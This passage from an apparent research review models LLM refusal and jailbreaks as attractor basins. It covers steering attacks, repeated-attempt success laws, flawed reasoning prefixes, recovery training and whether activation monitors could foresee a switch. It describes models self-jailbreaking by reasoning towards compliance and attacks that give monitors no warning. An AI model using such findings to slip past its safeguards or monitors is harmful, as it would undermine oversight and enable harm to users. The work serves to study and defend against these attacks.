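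Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never exactly match those from a prompt, but their proof doesn't show how close a prompt's activations can get. Their experiments suggest that they may not get very close, at least in small models. They steered three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, then searched for the tokens whose unsteered activations were nearest to the steered ones. The search usually returned the original prompt, to which the model gave its normal response. In one model, they also placed more and more examples of compliance before a harmful request. The model eventually complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Steering and text therefore seem to have produced similar behaviour through different activations.

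A model that resists text attacks may still be vulnerable to steering. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. One simple text attack worked on 93% of harmful requests against the ordinary version and on none against this one, but steering this version still worked on 91%. Other text attacks might have done better, but a developer can't judge from a steering result alone how exposed a model is to users who have no access to its internals.

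### Escape by chance

Random sampling can sometimes move a model into compliance without a well-aimed push. When noise is added to the two-valley equation, the chance of crossing the ridge in a given time is roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta V/D}$, where $\Delta V$ is the height of the ridge above the valley floor and $D$ is the noise strength. With $D = 0.025$, this factor is about 1 in 22,000 when the landscape is level ($h = 0$) and more than 1 in 3 when a prompt tilts it to $h = 0.3$.

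An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.001$, this is 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

The average over many prompts usually grows more slowly, because some prompts have a much smaller $p$ than others. The table compares two sets of harmful prompts with the same average chance of success per attempt. It shows the share of prompts that the model would refuse every time.

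| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt has a 0.5% chance | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

When the chance of success varies between prompts, the easy prompts succeed early and most of the remaining ones are the hardest. In the last column, the number of remaining refusals eventually falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law.

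In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-b}$ when the number of prompts with a success rate near $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for very small $p$. They checked this against records of repeated jailbreak attempts on several models, using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across prompts followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which it fell faster. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall.

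A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of a jailbreak from zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that predicts the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 samples, with an average error 86% lower than a baseline method's. Some models that looked robust in standard tests became much riskier once an attacker could try many times.

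If each jailbreak attempt has a small, independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts, even without basins. That growth is therefore not evidence for or against a ridge between refusing and complying.

### How added text changes the odds

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how this growth changes when an attacker adds adversarial text to a request. For a large number of samples $k$, they describe the chance that every answer is safe as

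$$C k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k},$$

where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. Without the added text, $\mu$ is zero and the chance falls as a power of $k$. With it, $\mu$ can be positive, and the chance then falls exponentially. (The success rate itself can't grow exponentially for long, since it can't exceed 100%. It approaches 100% exponentially fast.)

The value of $\mu$ depends on how safe the safest prompts are. If some are almost perfectly safe, they keep the average down and $\mu$ is zero. If the added text gives even these prompts some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, $\mu$ is positive. Suppose the text raised every prompt's chance in the evenly spread example by half a percentage point, to between 0.5% and 1.5%. The share of prompts that the model refused 1,000 times in a row would fall from 10% to 0.07%.

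Halder and colleagues use a spin glass, a model that physicists developed for disordered magnets, to explain why text might do this. It has many "spins", each pointing up or down, which influence one another with random strengths. No arrangement satisfies all the influences at once, so the energy landscape has many separate valleys. In the theory, an arrangement of spins stands for an answer, with ups and downs in place of words. The prompt sets the strengths of the influences, and arrangements with lower energy are more probable. The researchers label some valleys unsafe.

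*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* treats adversarial text as a magnetic field that favours arrangements near the centres of the unsafe valleys. A short text acts as a weak field, which leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, and the theory predicts a power law. A long text acts as a strong field, which gives every prompt some probability of an unsafe response, and the theory predicts exponential behaviour.

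The field changes the landscape by making the unsafe valleys deeper. In the theory, every answer is a fresh draw from the probabilities the prompt sets, so nothing moves from one valley to another. Its valleys are groups of similar answers, and a disturbed answer doesn't have to return to its group.

The theory matches real models qualitatively. Halder and colleagues compared the two kinds of growth with results from Llama and OLMo models. They used two automated methods to produce the adversarial text and another language model to judge the answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they found that the added text changed the safest end of the distribution of prompts. GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, still followed a power law under attack. But the formula they fitted follows from the distribution of safe-answer probabilities alone, so a good fit supports that part of the theory but doesn't show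 that real models have basins.

### A wall added from outside

Developers could also try to stop a model from leaving its usual region by changing its activations as it runs. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which uses the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. At every token, the method replaces the activation $h$ with

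$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it. If the position is at least $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula moves it up to $\tau$ and leaves all other directions alone. With $\tau = 10$, a position of 12 stays at 12, and a position of 7 becomes 10.

The researchers had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of answers that the models gave both as themselves and in different roles. This is close to the average position of an ordinary assistant answer. The cap is therefore in the middle of the normal range rather than at its edge, and it probably alters many ordinary answers too.

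Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, a user had asked Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The capped model still took on the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

A 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of answers harmful, because these jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

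The experiment shows that position along the axis affects compliance, but both the basin account and the belief account predict that. Because the wall acts at every token, the experiment can't show whether the model would stay in the safe region without it. A wall across one direction may also do little against jailbreaks that work along a different one.

### Settling quickly on the wrong answer

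Chen and colleagues also compared models that reason in vectors with models that write out their reasoning. They put five tokens in front of school maths problems, using access to the models' internals to choose tokens that misled the model without changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 41% to 25% and from 77% to 61% in two models that write out their reasoning. Five models that reason in vectors had originally scored between 24% and 56%, and all fell below 5%.

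The model trained with CODI fell from 56% to 4%. Duraipandian and colleagues found that the reasoning steps kept getting shorter under this same method. The two groups may not have tested identical models, but together the results suggest that a reasoning process can settle quickly and still be easy to mislead.

To find out how the attack affected the answer, Chen and colleagues gave models the altered question together with their reasoning from the original one. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning, recovered completely, with accuracy rising from 32% to 70%. CODI's accuracy rose only from 3% to 26%, less than half its normal level. Part of the attack's effect on CODI must therefore have bypassed the latent steps, presumably because the model also used the altered question directly when it wrote the answer.

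In the image models, the latent vectors hardly changed under attack, even though the answers became wrong. LVR still answered 72% of one set of ordinary questions correctly when its latent vectors were replaced with zeros. The vectors were stable but had almost no influence on the answer, so their stability gave no protection.

Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it gives a model more chances to reconsider a misleading start. But they measured wrong answers to maths and visual questions, not compliance with harmful requests, so the advantage might not carry over to refusal. In the self-jailbreaking traces that Yong and Bach studied, the model recognised the harm, then used its written reasoning to justify complying.

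### The cost of a deep basin

A change that makes it harder to push a model out of refusal can also make it easier to push the model into refusal. In the two-valley equation, a tilt that moves the ridge further from refusal also moves it closer to compliance. In a model with such a tilt, an alarming word in a harmless request might be enough to trigger a refusal. Klinshov and colleagues propose measuring a separate threshold for each direction when a system can switch both ways.

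Deepening both valleys makes the model harder to jailbreak, but it also makes it harder to get the model to stop once a jailbreak has succeeded. If the rule is $4x - x^3$, the attractors move to $-2$ and $+2$, so a push has to exceed 2 in either direction. The ridge between them is also 16 times as high as before.

There is little evidence here on how much excessive refusal such changes would cause. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the assistant end slightly increased refusals in some models, but they were testing jailbreaks, where refusal is often appropriate. Their four capability tests for capping did not focus on harmless requests that look harmful, where unnecessary refusals are most likely.

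A landscape that depends strongly on the request would be better than one with two deep valleys. Refusal should be the only attractor for a harmful request, as it is in the two-valley equation when $h$ is below $-0.385$, and compliance should be the only attractor for a harmless one. A brief push would then have no lasting effect. A jailbreak could still change the landscape by disguising the harm, but the model would return to refusing once the disguise stopped working.

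## Can a model recover after being pushed off course?

Suppose a model has started reasoning towards a harmful answer. If it is still inside the refusal basin, it should return to refusing without help. If it has crossed the boundary, it should continue until something pushes it back across, and one push should be enough. If a jailbreak prompt has changed the landscape so that refusal is no longer an attractor, the effect of a brief push will wear off, and the model will return to refusing only once someone removes or outweighs the cause. On the belief account, there is no pull in either direction, so the model should change course only when new text shifts the total evidence.

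Researchers test recovery by taking the opening, or prefix, of a reasoning trace that was heading for a harmful answer and inserting it at the start of the model's chain of thought. They let the model continue from there and count how often its final answer is safe. The prefix resembles a state push because it is inserted once, with no further intervention. But it stays in the context, so a model may fail to recover only because it is still responding to the prefix.

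### Following a bad start

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 313 harmful requests. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and had the other models continue it. They did the same with the safest model's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

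| Model | Its own reasoning | Opening from the least safe model | Opening from the safest distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B (least safe) | 14 | 13 | 51 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 36 | 21 | 64 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 58 | 45 | 71 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 68 | 48 | 69 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B (safest) | 72 | 35 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 77 | 84 |

The safest distilled model lost half of its safe answers after a bad opening. Qwen3-4B, which comes from a different family, became less safe even with the better opening, because that opening came from a model less safe than itself. The paper reports a 91.7% benefit from the better opening, but this is an average of relative gains, and the smallest model's jump from 14% to 51% accounts for most of it. Across the four models that received the opening from their safer relative, the average score rose from 44% to 64%.

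A model can recognise bad reasoning and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave distilled models a maths, science or coding question along with reasoning about a different question. Most of the models correctly said that the reasoning was irrelevant. When the researchers inserted the same reasoning into the models' own chains of thought, accuracy dropped sharply because the models tended to continue it. Short irrelevant openings disrupted larger models more than smaller ones. A cue to stop and think again helped considerably when the inserted reasoning contained errors, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved without inserted reasoning.

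Yang and colleagues also inserted a harmful question and a jailbreak prompt into the models' reasoning about a harmless problem. The smallest models gave the fewest harmful answers. When the attack was in the user's message instead, the trend reversed for the distilled models, and larger ones tended to give fewer harmful answers. A model's resistance to one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

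### A push in the other direction

If a jailbroken model has crossed a boundary, a single push back across it should have a lasting effect. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, using six models that reason about images and text. A separate model scored each reasoning step for safety. Whenever a step scored below a threshold, the system discarded it, inserted a short reminder to think safely, and had the reasoning model write the step again. On one benchmark, the attack success rate against one of the models fell from 69% to 6%, while accuracy on a visual maths test hardly changed (from 65.2% to 65.0%).

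The researchers then allowed these corrections only in the first few steps of the trace. In all three pairings of model and benchmark, correcting at most the first three steps reduced successful attacks to a low level. When three models wrote up to 20 versions of the next step without the reminder, even the safest version scored below the threshold. With the reminder, two versions were enough. Reminders that told the model to think again, without mentioning safety, also failed.

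This is roughly how a system beyond a basin boundary should behave. But the reminder stays in the context, so it may be outweighing the jailbreak at every later step rather than having moved the model into another basin. Deleting the reminder afterwards, as suggested earlier for inserted misinformation, would help distinguish these two explanations. Sampling a single step 20 times also doesn't show that the model would never have recovered later in the trace.

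### Practising recovery

Peng and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called RECAP to train models to recover. The model makes many attempts at each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For half of the safety prompts, each attempt starts with a prefix of up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. The prefix leads towards compliance for harmful requests and towards refusal for harmless requests that look dangerous. Training applies only to the text the model writes after the prefix. The score depends only on the final answer, so a model that follows the prefix scores badly.

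The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 maths problems. None of these prompts had a prefix. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same models on the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of safe answers, the next two show the percentage of harmless requests that the model helped with, and the last three show scores on maths tests.

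| Test | Llama 8B: original | Llama 8B: baseline | Llama 8B: RECAP | Qwen 14B: original | Qwen 14B: baseline | Qwen 14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with a flawed prefix | 45.0 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Jailbreaks (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
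| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The baseline models refused almost every plain harmful request, but a flawed prefix lowered their scores by nearly 20 points, compared with about one point for the RECAP models. RECAP also improved scores on jailbreaks without a prefix by about 15 points on average (the paper's 21% is a relative gain). Three people who scored a sample of 250 answers found a similar difference between the two methods.

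The prefixes had to be flawed for this to work. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the reasoning with safe prefixes, and the model ended up less safe than the baseline. It could score well by continuing a good start, so it wasn't trained to correct a bad one.

To see when the models changed course, Peng and colleagues located the first point after the prefix at which the model questioned its own reasoning. This came in the first quarter of the newly written reasoning for 31.1% of prompts, in the second for 32.1%, in the third for 24.8% and in the last for 12.0%. If the timing were random, each quarter would account for 25%, so first reflections leaned only slightly towards the start. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote only about 200 tokens of reasoning on this test, so a quarter was two or three sentences.

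RECAP models also often questioned their own reasoning when there was no prefix to correct. On the WildJailbreak prompts, they did so in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the baseline.

### Learning from its own mistakes

A prefix from another model may not resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its prefixes from the model being trained. A separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning. When it finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the system cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the prefix. The model later continues from that point and scores well only if it ends with a safe answer. The system stores 256 prefixes and drops the oldest first, so that training keeps up with the model's current mistakes.

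The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own reproduction of RECAP, since its code was not yet public.

| Model | Test | Ordinary training | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| | Fortress | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | WildJailbreak | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| | Fortress | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
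| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| | Fortress | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

RECAP did not help Qwen3-8B, while Self-ReSET helped all three models. After Self-ReSET, each model complied with at least 96% of harmless requests and scored close to or above its original level in maths.

A higher safety score doesn't show that a model has become better at recovering. If a fraction $u$ of traces becomes unsafe, a fraction $r$ of those recovers, and all the other traces end safely, then the share of safe answers is

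$$S = 1 - u(1 - r).$$

A model that enters unsafe reasoning half the time and recovers in 80% of those cases gives 90% safe answers, the same rate as a model that enters unsafe reasoning 10% of the time and never recovers. Zhang and colleagues describe an example of each kind of improvement. In one trace the trained model drifted towards compliance and then recovered, and in another it never drifted.

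They also measured $r$ directly, as the share of traces flagged by the guard that still ended in a safe answer. Self-ReSET had the highest recovery rate. This comparison is imperfect because each model has its own set of flagged traces, and the mistakes that remain after training may be easier or harder to correct than those training removed. The guard also missed about a third of the unsafe openings in a separate check. Starting every model from the same unsafe prefix avoids the first problem, since it sets each model's $u$ to 1.

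*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds less evidence about recovery itself. The researchers have a model reason about written safety rules, sometimes starting from a flawed prefix, and fine-tune it on the attempts that end well. This raised a distilled 14-billion-parameter model's average safety on six sets of jailbreaks from 22% to 94%. The gain was somewhat smaller when they left out the prefixes. But putting the rules in the prompt raised average safety to 84% without any training, so most of the improvement didn't require practice at recovering. The researchers also did not test the finished model on flawed prefixes.

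### Is there a point of no return?

If a boundary separates safe and unsafe basins in reasoning, a model should recover from a short flawed prefix but not from a long one. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They collected unsafe reasoning traces on jailbreak prompts, cut them to different lengths and had three models continue from them. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for two of the models.

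| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 100 | 250 | 500 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | None | 13.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| | Ordinary | 31.3 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| | RECAP | 38.9 | 32.8 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| | Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 7.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| | Ordinary | 56.6 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 40.6 |
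| | RECAP | 60.4 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| | Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

Average recovery falls gradually with length, but each request could still have a sharp threshold. If those thresholds were spread evenly between 50 and 750 tokens, the average would fall in a straight line over that range.

There is also no result for a prefix of zero tokens. The researchers chose prompts that had already produced unsafe reasoning, so the untrained models might have given few safe answers even without a prefix. The low scores at 50 tokens may be due to the difficult prompts as much as to the prefix.

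The belief formula with feedback, from the earlier discussion of abrupt switching, shows what a boundary would look like for one request. Suppose the prompt contributes −1 to the log-odds that the next sentence complies. Each complying sentence in the context adds 0.2, and each refusing sentence subtracts 0.2. Every sentence in the prefix complies. The table compares this case with one where the prefix has the same effect but the sentences the model writes after it have none.

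| Complying sentences in the prefix | Chance of ending in refusal, own sentences count | Chance of refusal, only the prefix counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 73% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 9% | 35% |
| 10 | 1% | 27% |

With feedback, the boundary is at five sentences. A trace that starts on either side tends to move further away from it, which makes the curve much steeper. Stronger evidence per sentence would also produce a steep curve, so steepness alone doesn't prove feedback. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to continue each request many times from each length and check whether the odds also move away from one half as the model writes more.

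Experiments should also vary the prefix's length separately from its severity. A longer prefix usually contains more explicit plans for complying, so either length or severity could cause a fall in recovery. Harmless text of the same length would control for length.

### Does more time to think help?

A model that tends to return to refusing should do so more often if it has more time to reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. In some tests, an attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a maths problem by inserting text the model had been told to ignore. The attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. In a few cases it rose before falling, apparently because a model with very little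 time couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. On average, they needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three, and 23 at the highest. But another AI model that rewrote harmful requests to get around refusals succeeded within a few attempts at every level. The researchers think this happened because many of the rewritten requests no longer clearly broke the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply its rules, but it can't help much with requests the rules don't cover.

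In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. They stopped the reasoning at the set length, or prompted the model to continue if it finished early. With more reasoning, one model's success at ignoring instructions hidden in a document rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 70%.

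Over the same range, the reasoning itself became less safe. For harmful requests, the share of traces without unsafe content fell by 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts, but with a small chance of unsafe content at each token instead of each attempt.

Together, these two results show that a model's recovery rate can rise without the model becoming harder to jailbreak. If 30% of short traces contain unsafe content and none of those recover, 70% of answers are safe. If 60% of long traces contain unsafe content and half of those recover, 70% of answers are still safe, even though the recovery rate has risen from zero to 50%.

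The benefit of extra reasoning time also seems to depend on how robust the model already is. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images an attacker has subtly altered. One reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part to withstand such changes, after which the gain was significant. In another test, they told models to ignore text in an image while an attacker adjusted the image to force a particular reply. The instruction made the most robust of three models much harder to attack but gave the least robust one no protection. The researchers argue that a model can't follow a protective instruction if the attack has disrupted its ability to follow instructions.

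In the simple switching model from the discussion of generated tokens, a longer trace brings the odds of refusal closer to their long-run value. That favours refusal only if, at each token, a complying trace is more likely to switch to refusing than a refusing trace is to switch to complying. Otherwise, extra reasoning gives the model more opportunity to reason its way into complying, as in self-jailbreaking.

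### A wider basin or a habit of checking?

Training on flawed prefixes may have widened the refusal basin, or it may have taught models to stop and check their reasoning. If each sentence had a 10% chance of prompting a check that leads to refusal, the model would recover in 65% of cases within 10 sentences and in 96% within 30. This recovery would require no restoring force, and a severe prefix would be no harder to recover from than a mild one, as long as the check still worked.

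RECAP models reflect more often, and their reflection is spread through the trace. Both findings fit a habit of this kind. But reflection can't explain every safe answer, because the baseline models answered at least 73% of the WildJailbreak prompts safely and reflected on only 44%.

In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought with flawed reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98% and 96% of plain harmful requests, compared with 70% and 73% for the baseline models. Because the RECAP models had no chance to check the reasoning before answering, they may have learned to rely more on the request than on the reasoning that follows it. That would fit the landscape described earlier, in which refusal is the only attractor for a harmful request.

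The same explanation might account for the much lower scores that Zhang and colleagues found for RECAP. Their prefixes followed jailbreak prompts, which disguise the harm, so a model that went back to the request would have less reason to refuse. If so, the prompt would change the landscape for as long as it stayed in the context. The two studies also used different prefixes and separately trained models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running plain and disguised versions of the same requests with the same prefixes would test this explanation.

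Researchers could test whether recovery reflects a basin of attraction or a habit of checking by varying the severity of the prefix and the amount of reasoning allowed after it. If checking is responsible, more reasoning should increase recovery at every level of severity. If there is a basin boundary, the model should recover from mild prefixes but not severe ones, and more reasoning should make little difference when the prefix has pushed the model well past the boundary.

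## Could a switch be detected before it happens?

An attractor basin gets flatter before it disappears, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists call this critical slowing down and look for it as a warning of sudden change. If a conversation gradually weakened a model's refusal basin, the same slowing might be detectable before the model wrote anything harmful.

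### Slower recovery

In the two-valley equation, a small deviation from the left attractor $x^*$ shrinks at the rate

$$\kappa = 3(x^*)^2 - 1.$$

This rate is 2 at $h = 0$ and falls to zero at about $h = 0.385$, where the left valley disappears. An observer can estimate it without pushing the system, as long as random noise is already doing so. When recovery is slow, the effects of successive jolts pile up, so the state varies more. Less of each deviation has gone by the time of the next measurement, so successive measurements are also more alike. For weak noise of strength $\sigma$ and measurements a time $\delta$ apart, the variance and the correlation $\rho$ between one measurement and the next are approximately

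$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}, \qquad \rho = e^{-\kappa\delta}.$$

The table uses measurements one time unit apart.

| Input $h$ | Recovery rate | Time for a deviation to shrink to 37% | Variance, relative to $h = 0$ | Correlation between successive measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
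| 0.38 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

The last row applies only if the noise is extremely weak. At $h = 0.38$ the ridge is less than 0.001 high, compared with 0.25 at $h = 0$, so ordinary noise would have carried the system across much earlier.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn this into a forecast. The method estimates the recovery rate from the correlation, squares it, and extends the trend. The squared rate falls roughly in a straight line as the system approaches the point where the valley disappears. In the table, the squared rates at $h = 0.2$ and $h = 0.3$ are 1.74 and 0.73. A straight line through them reaches zero at about $h = 0.373$, close to the true value of 0.385.

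According to Ashwin and colleagues, such a forecast requires that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, that the noise be weak, that the data give a reliable estimate of the recovery rate, and that the trend continue for as long as the forecast assumes.

Conversations will often be too short to meet the third condition. With $n$ measurements, the standard error of the correlation is about $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/n}$. For ten turns this is roughly 0.3, as large as the difference between the rows for $h = 0$ and $h = 0.3$. A reasoning trace with hundreds of sentences would provide more data, as would replaying the same conversation many times. The fourth condition is a different kind of problem, because an attacker can stop escalating gradually at any turn and make one large jump.

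### Switches that give no warning

Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by gradual change, by noise, and by change too fast for the system to follow. *Early warning signals*, a review of ecological research by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), also discusses large external shocks.

| Cause | In the two-valley picture | Slower recovery beforehand? | Possible counterpart in a language model |
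|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | $h$ rises slowly past 0.385 | Yes | Escalation over many turns |
| Noise | Random jolts carry the ball over the ridge | No | An unlucky series of sampled tokens |
| Change that is too fast | The landscape slides away under the ball | Not reliably | Unclear |
| Shock | One large push carries the ball over the ridge | No | A single adversarial prompt |

In the third row, the least intuitive case, the whole landscape slides to the left at a steady speed with $h = 0$, and the ball in the left valley lags behind. If the speed exceeds 0.385, the ball falls so far behind that the ridge passes underneath it and it ends up in the right valley. The left valley never disappears or gets shallower, so measuring the shape of the landscape at any moment would not reveal the coming switch.

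A one-shot adversarial prompt should give no warning of this kind, because the whole prompt is present before the model starts writing, which leaves no earlier series of states to check for slower recovery. Gradual escalation over several turns is a better candidate, but two earlier findings make slowing doubtful even there. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message. If the model keeps little memory of its earlier position, there is hardly any recovery to slow down. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that activations seemed to stay in a benign region throughout successful multi-turn attacks.

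An attack can also combine gradual change with a shock. At $h = 0.3$, a push of 0.45, rather than 1, is enough to cross the ridge. A monitor that detected the change in $h$ could warn that the model had become easier to push, but it could not predict whether or when the push would come.

Even gradual change can tip a system without first slowing its recovery from disturbances. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a chaotic prey population that collapses when predation passes a threshold. The population varies less as it approaches the collapse, so an observer waiting for the variance to rise would wrongly think it was safe. The chaotic rule from the discussion of reasoning traces can also switch without this warning. If its multiplier rises from 3.9 to above 4, $x$ can exceed 1, and the next step then makes it negative, which flips the system between complying and refusing. Small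 differences in the size of $x$ grow on average both before and after this happens, so there is no recovery rate to measure.

Detection also depends on which variable researchers measure. In another ecological model, of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators, warning signs appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise affected juveniles alone. A language model's activations have thousands of directions, and a researcher could easily monitor one in which slowing doesn't appear.

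### Warnings without a second basin

Slower recovery can also occur when no valley is about to disappear. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of a prey population that shrinks smoothly as predation increases. Its variance and the correlation between successive measurements both rise, as they would before a collapse.

The one-valley rule from the start of the discussion, $-x - x^3 + h$, behaves the same way. Its recovery rate is $1 + 3(x^*)^2$. As the input rises from $-2$ to 0, the rate falls from 4 to 1 and the variance quadruples. As the input rises further to $+2$, the rate returns to 4. Recovery is slowest just where the system passes from refusing to complying, although there is only one basin throughout. So slower recovery before a jailbreak could be a useful warning, but it wouldn't prove that the model has two basins.

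Rising variance alone is even weaker evidence. If a model complies with probability $p$, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which rises from about 0.05 when $p$ is 5% to 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, whatever makes $p$ rise. The belief account, in which evidence adds up, therefore also predicts more variable behaviour near the switch.

### A theory of drifting severity

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, applies these ideas to reasoning that gets worse without an attacker. The state is one number, $x$, between 0 and 1, for the severity of the bias or toxicity in the reasoning so far. It changes according to

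$$dx = \left[\alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma\right]dt + \sigma(x)\,dW.$$

The $\alpha$ term represents harmful text making further harmful text more likely. The $\beta$ term represents safety training, which has a stronger restraining effect as severity rises, and $\gamma$ adds new bias at a constant rate. The last term is random noise, which Carson lets grow with severity.

In Carson's account, the reasoning corrects itself if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$ and escalates if $\alpha$ is larger. When the two are nearly equal, recovery may slow down and fluctuations may grow. Carson also considers the first-passage time, which is how long severity takes to reach a level that counts as harmful. Its average is very sensitive to the strength of the drift relative to the noise, so a small change in either could turn a rare event into a common one.

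However, the equation doesn't have the threshold that Carson describes. If $\gamma$ is zero, the drift vanishes at $x = 0$ and at

$$x = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

For any positive $\alpha$, the first of these is unstable and the second is stable. Without noise, severity therefore settles at the second point from any positive start, so there is only one basin. With $\beta = 1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 to 2 moves this stable point smoothly from 0.33 to 0.5 to 0.67. The recovery rate there is $\alpha$, so it doesn't fall to zero when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. A positive $\gamma$ moves the stable point up and makes recovery faster, but there is still only one stable point.

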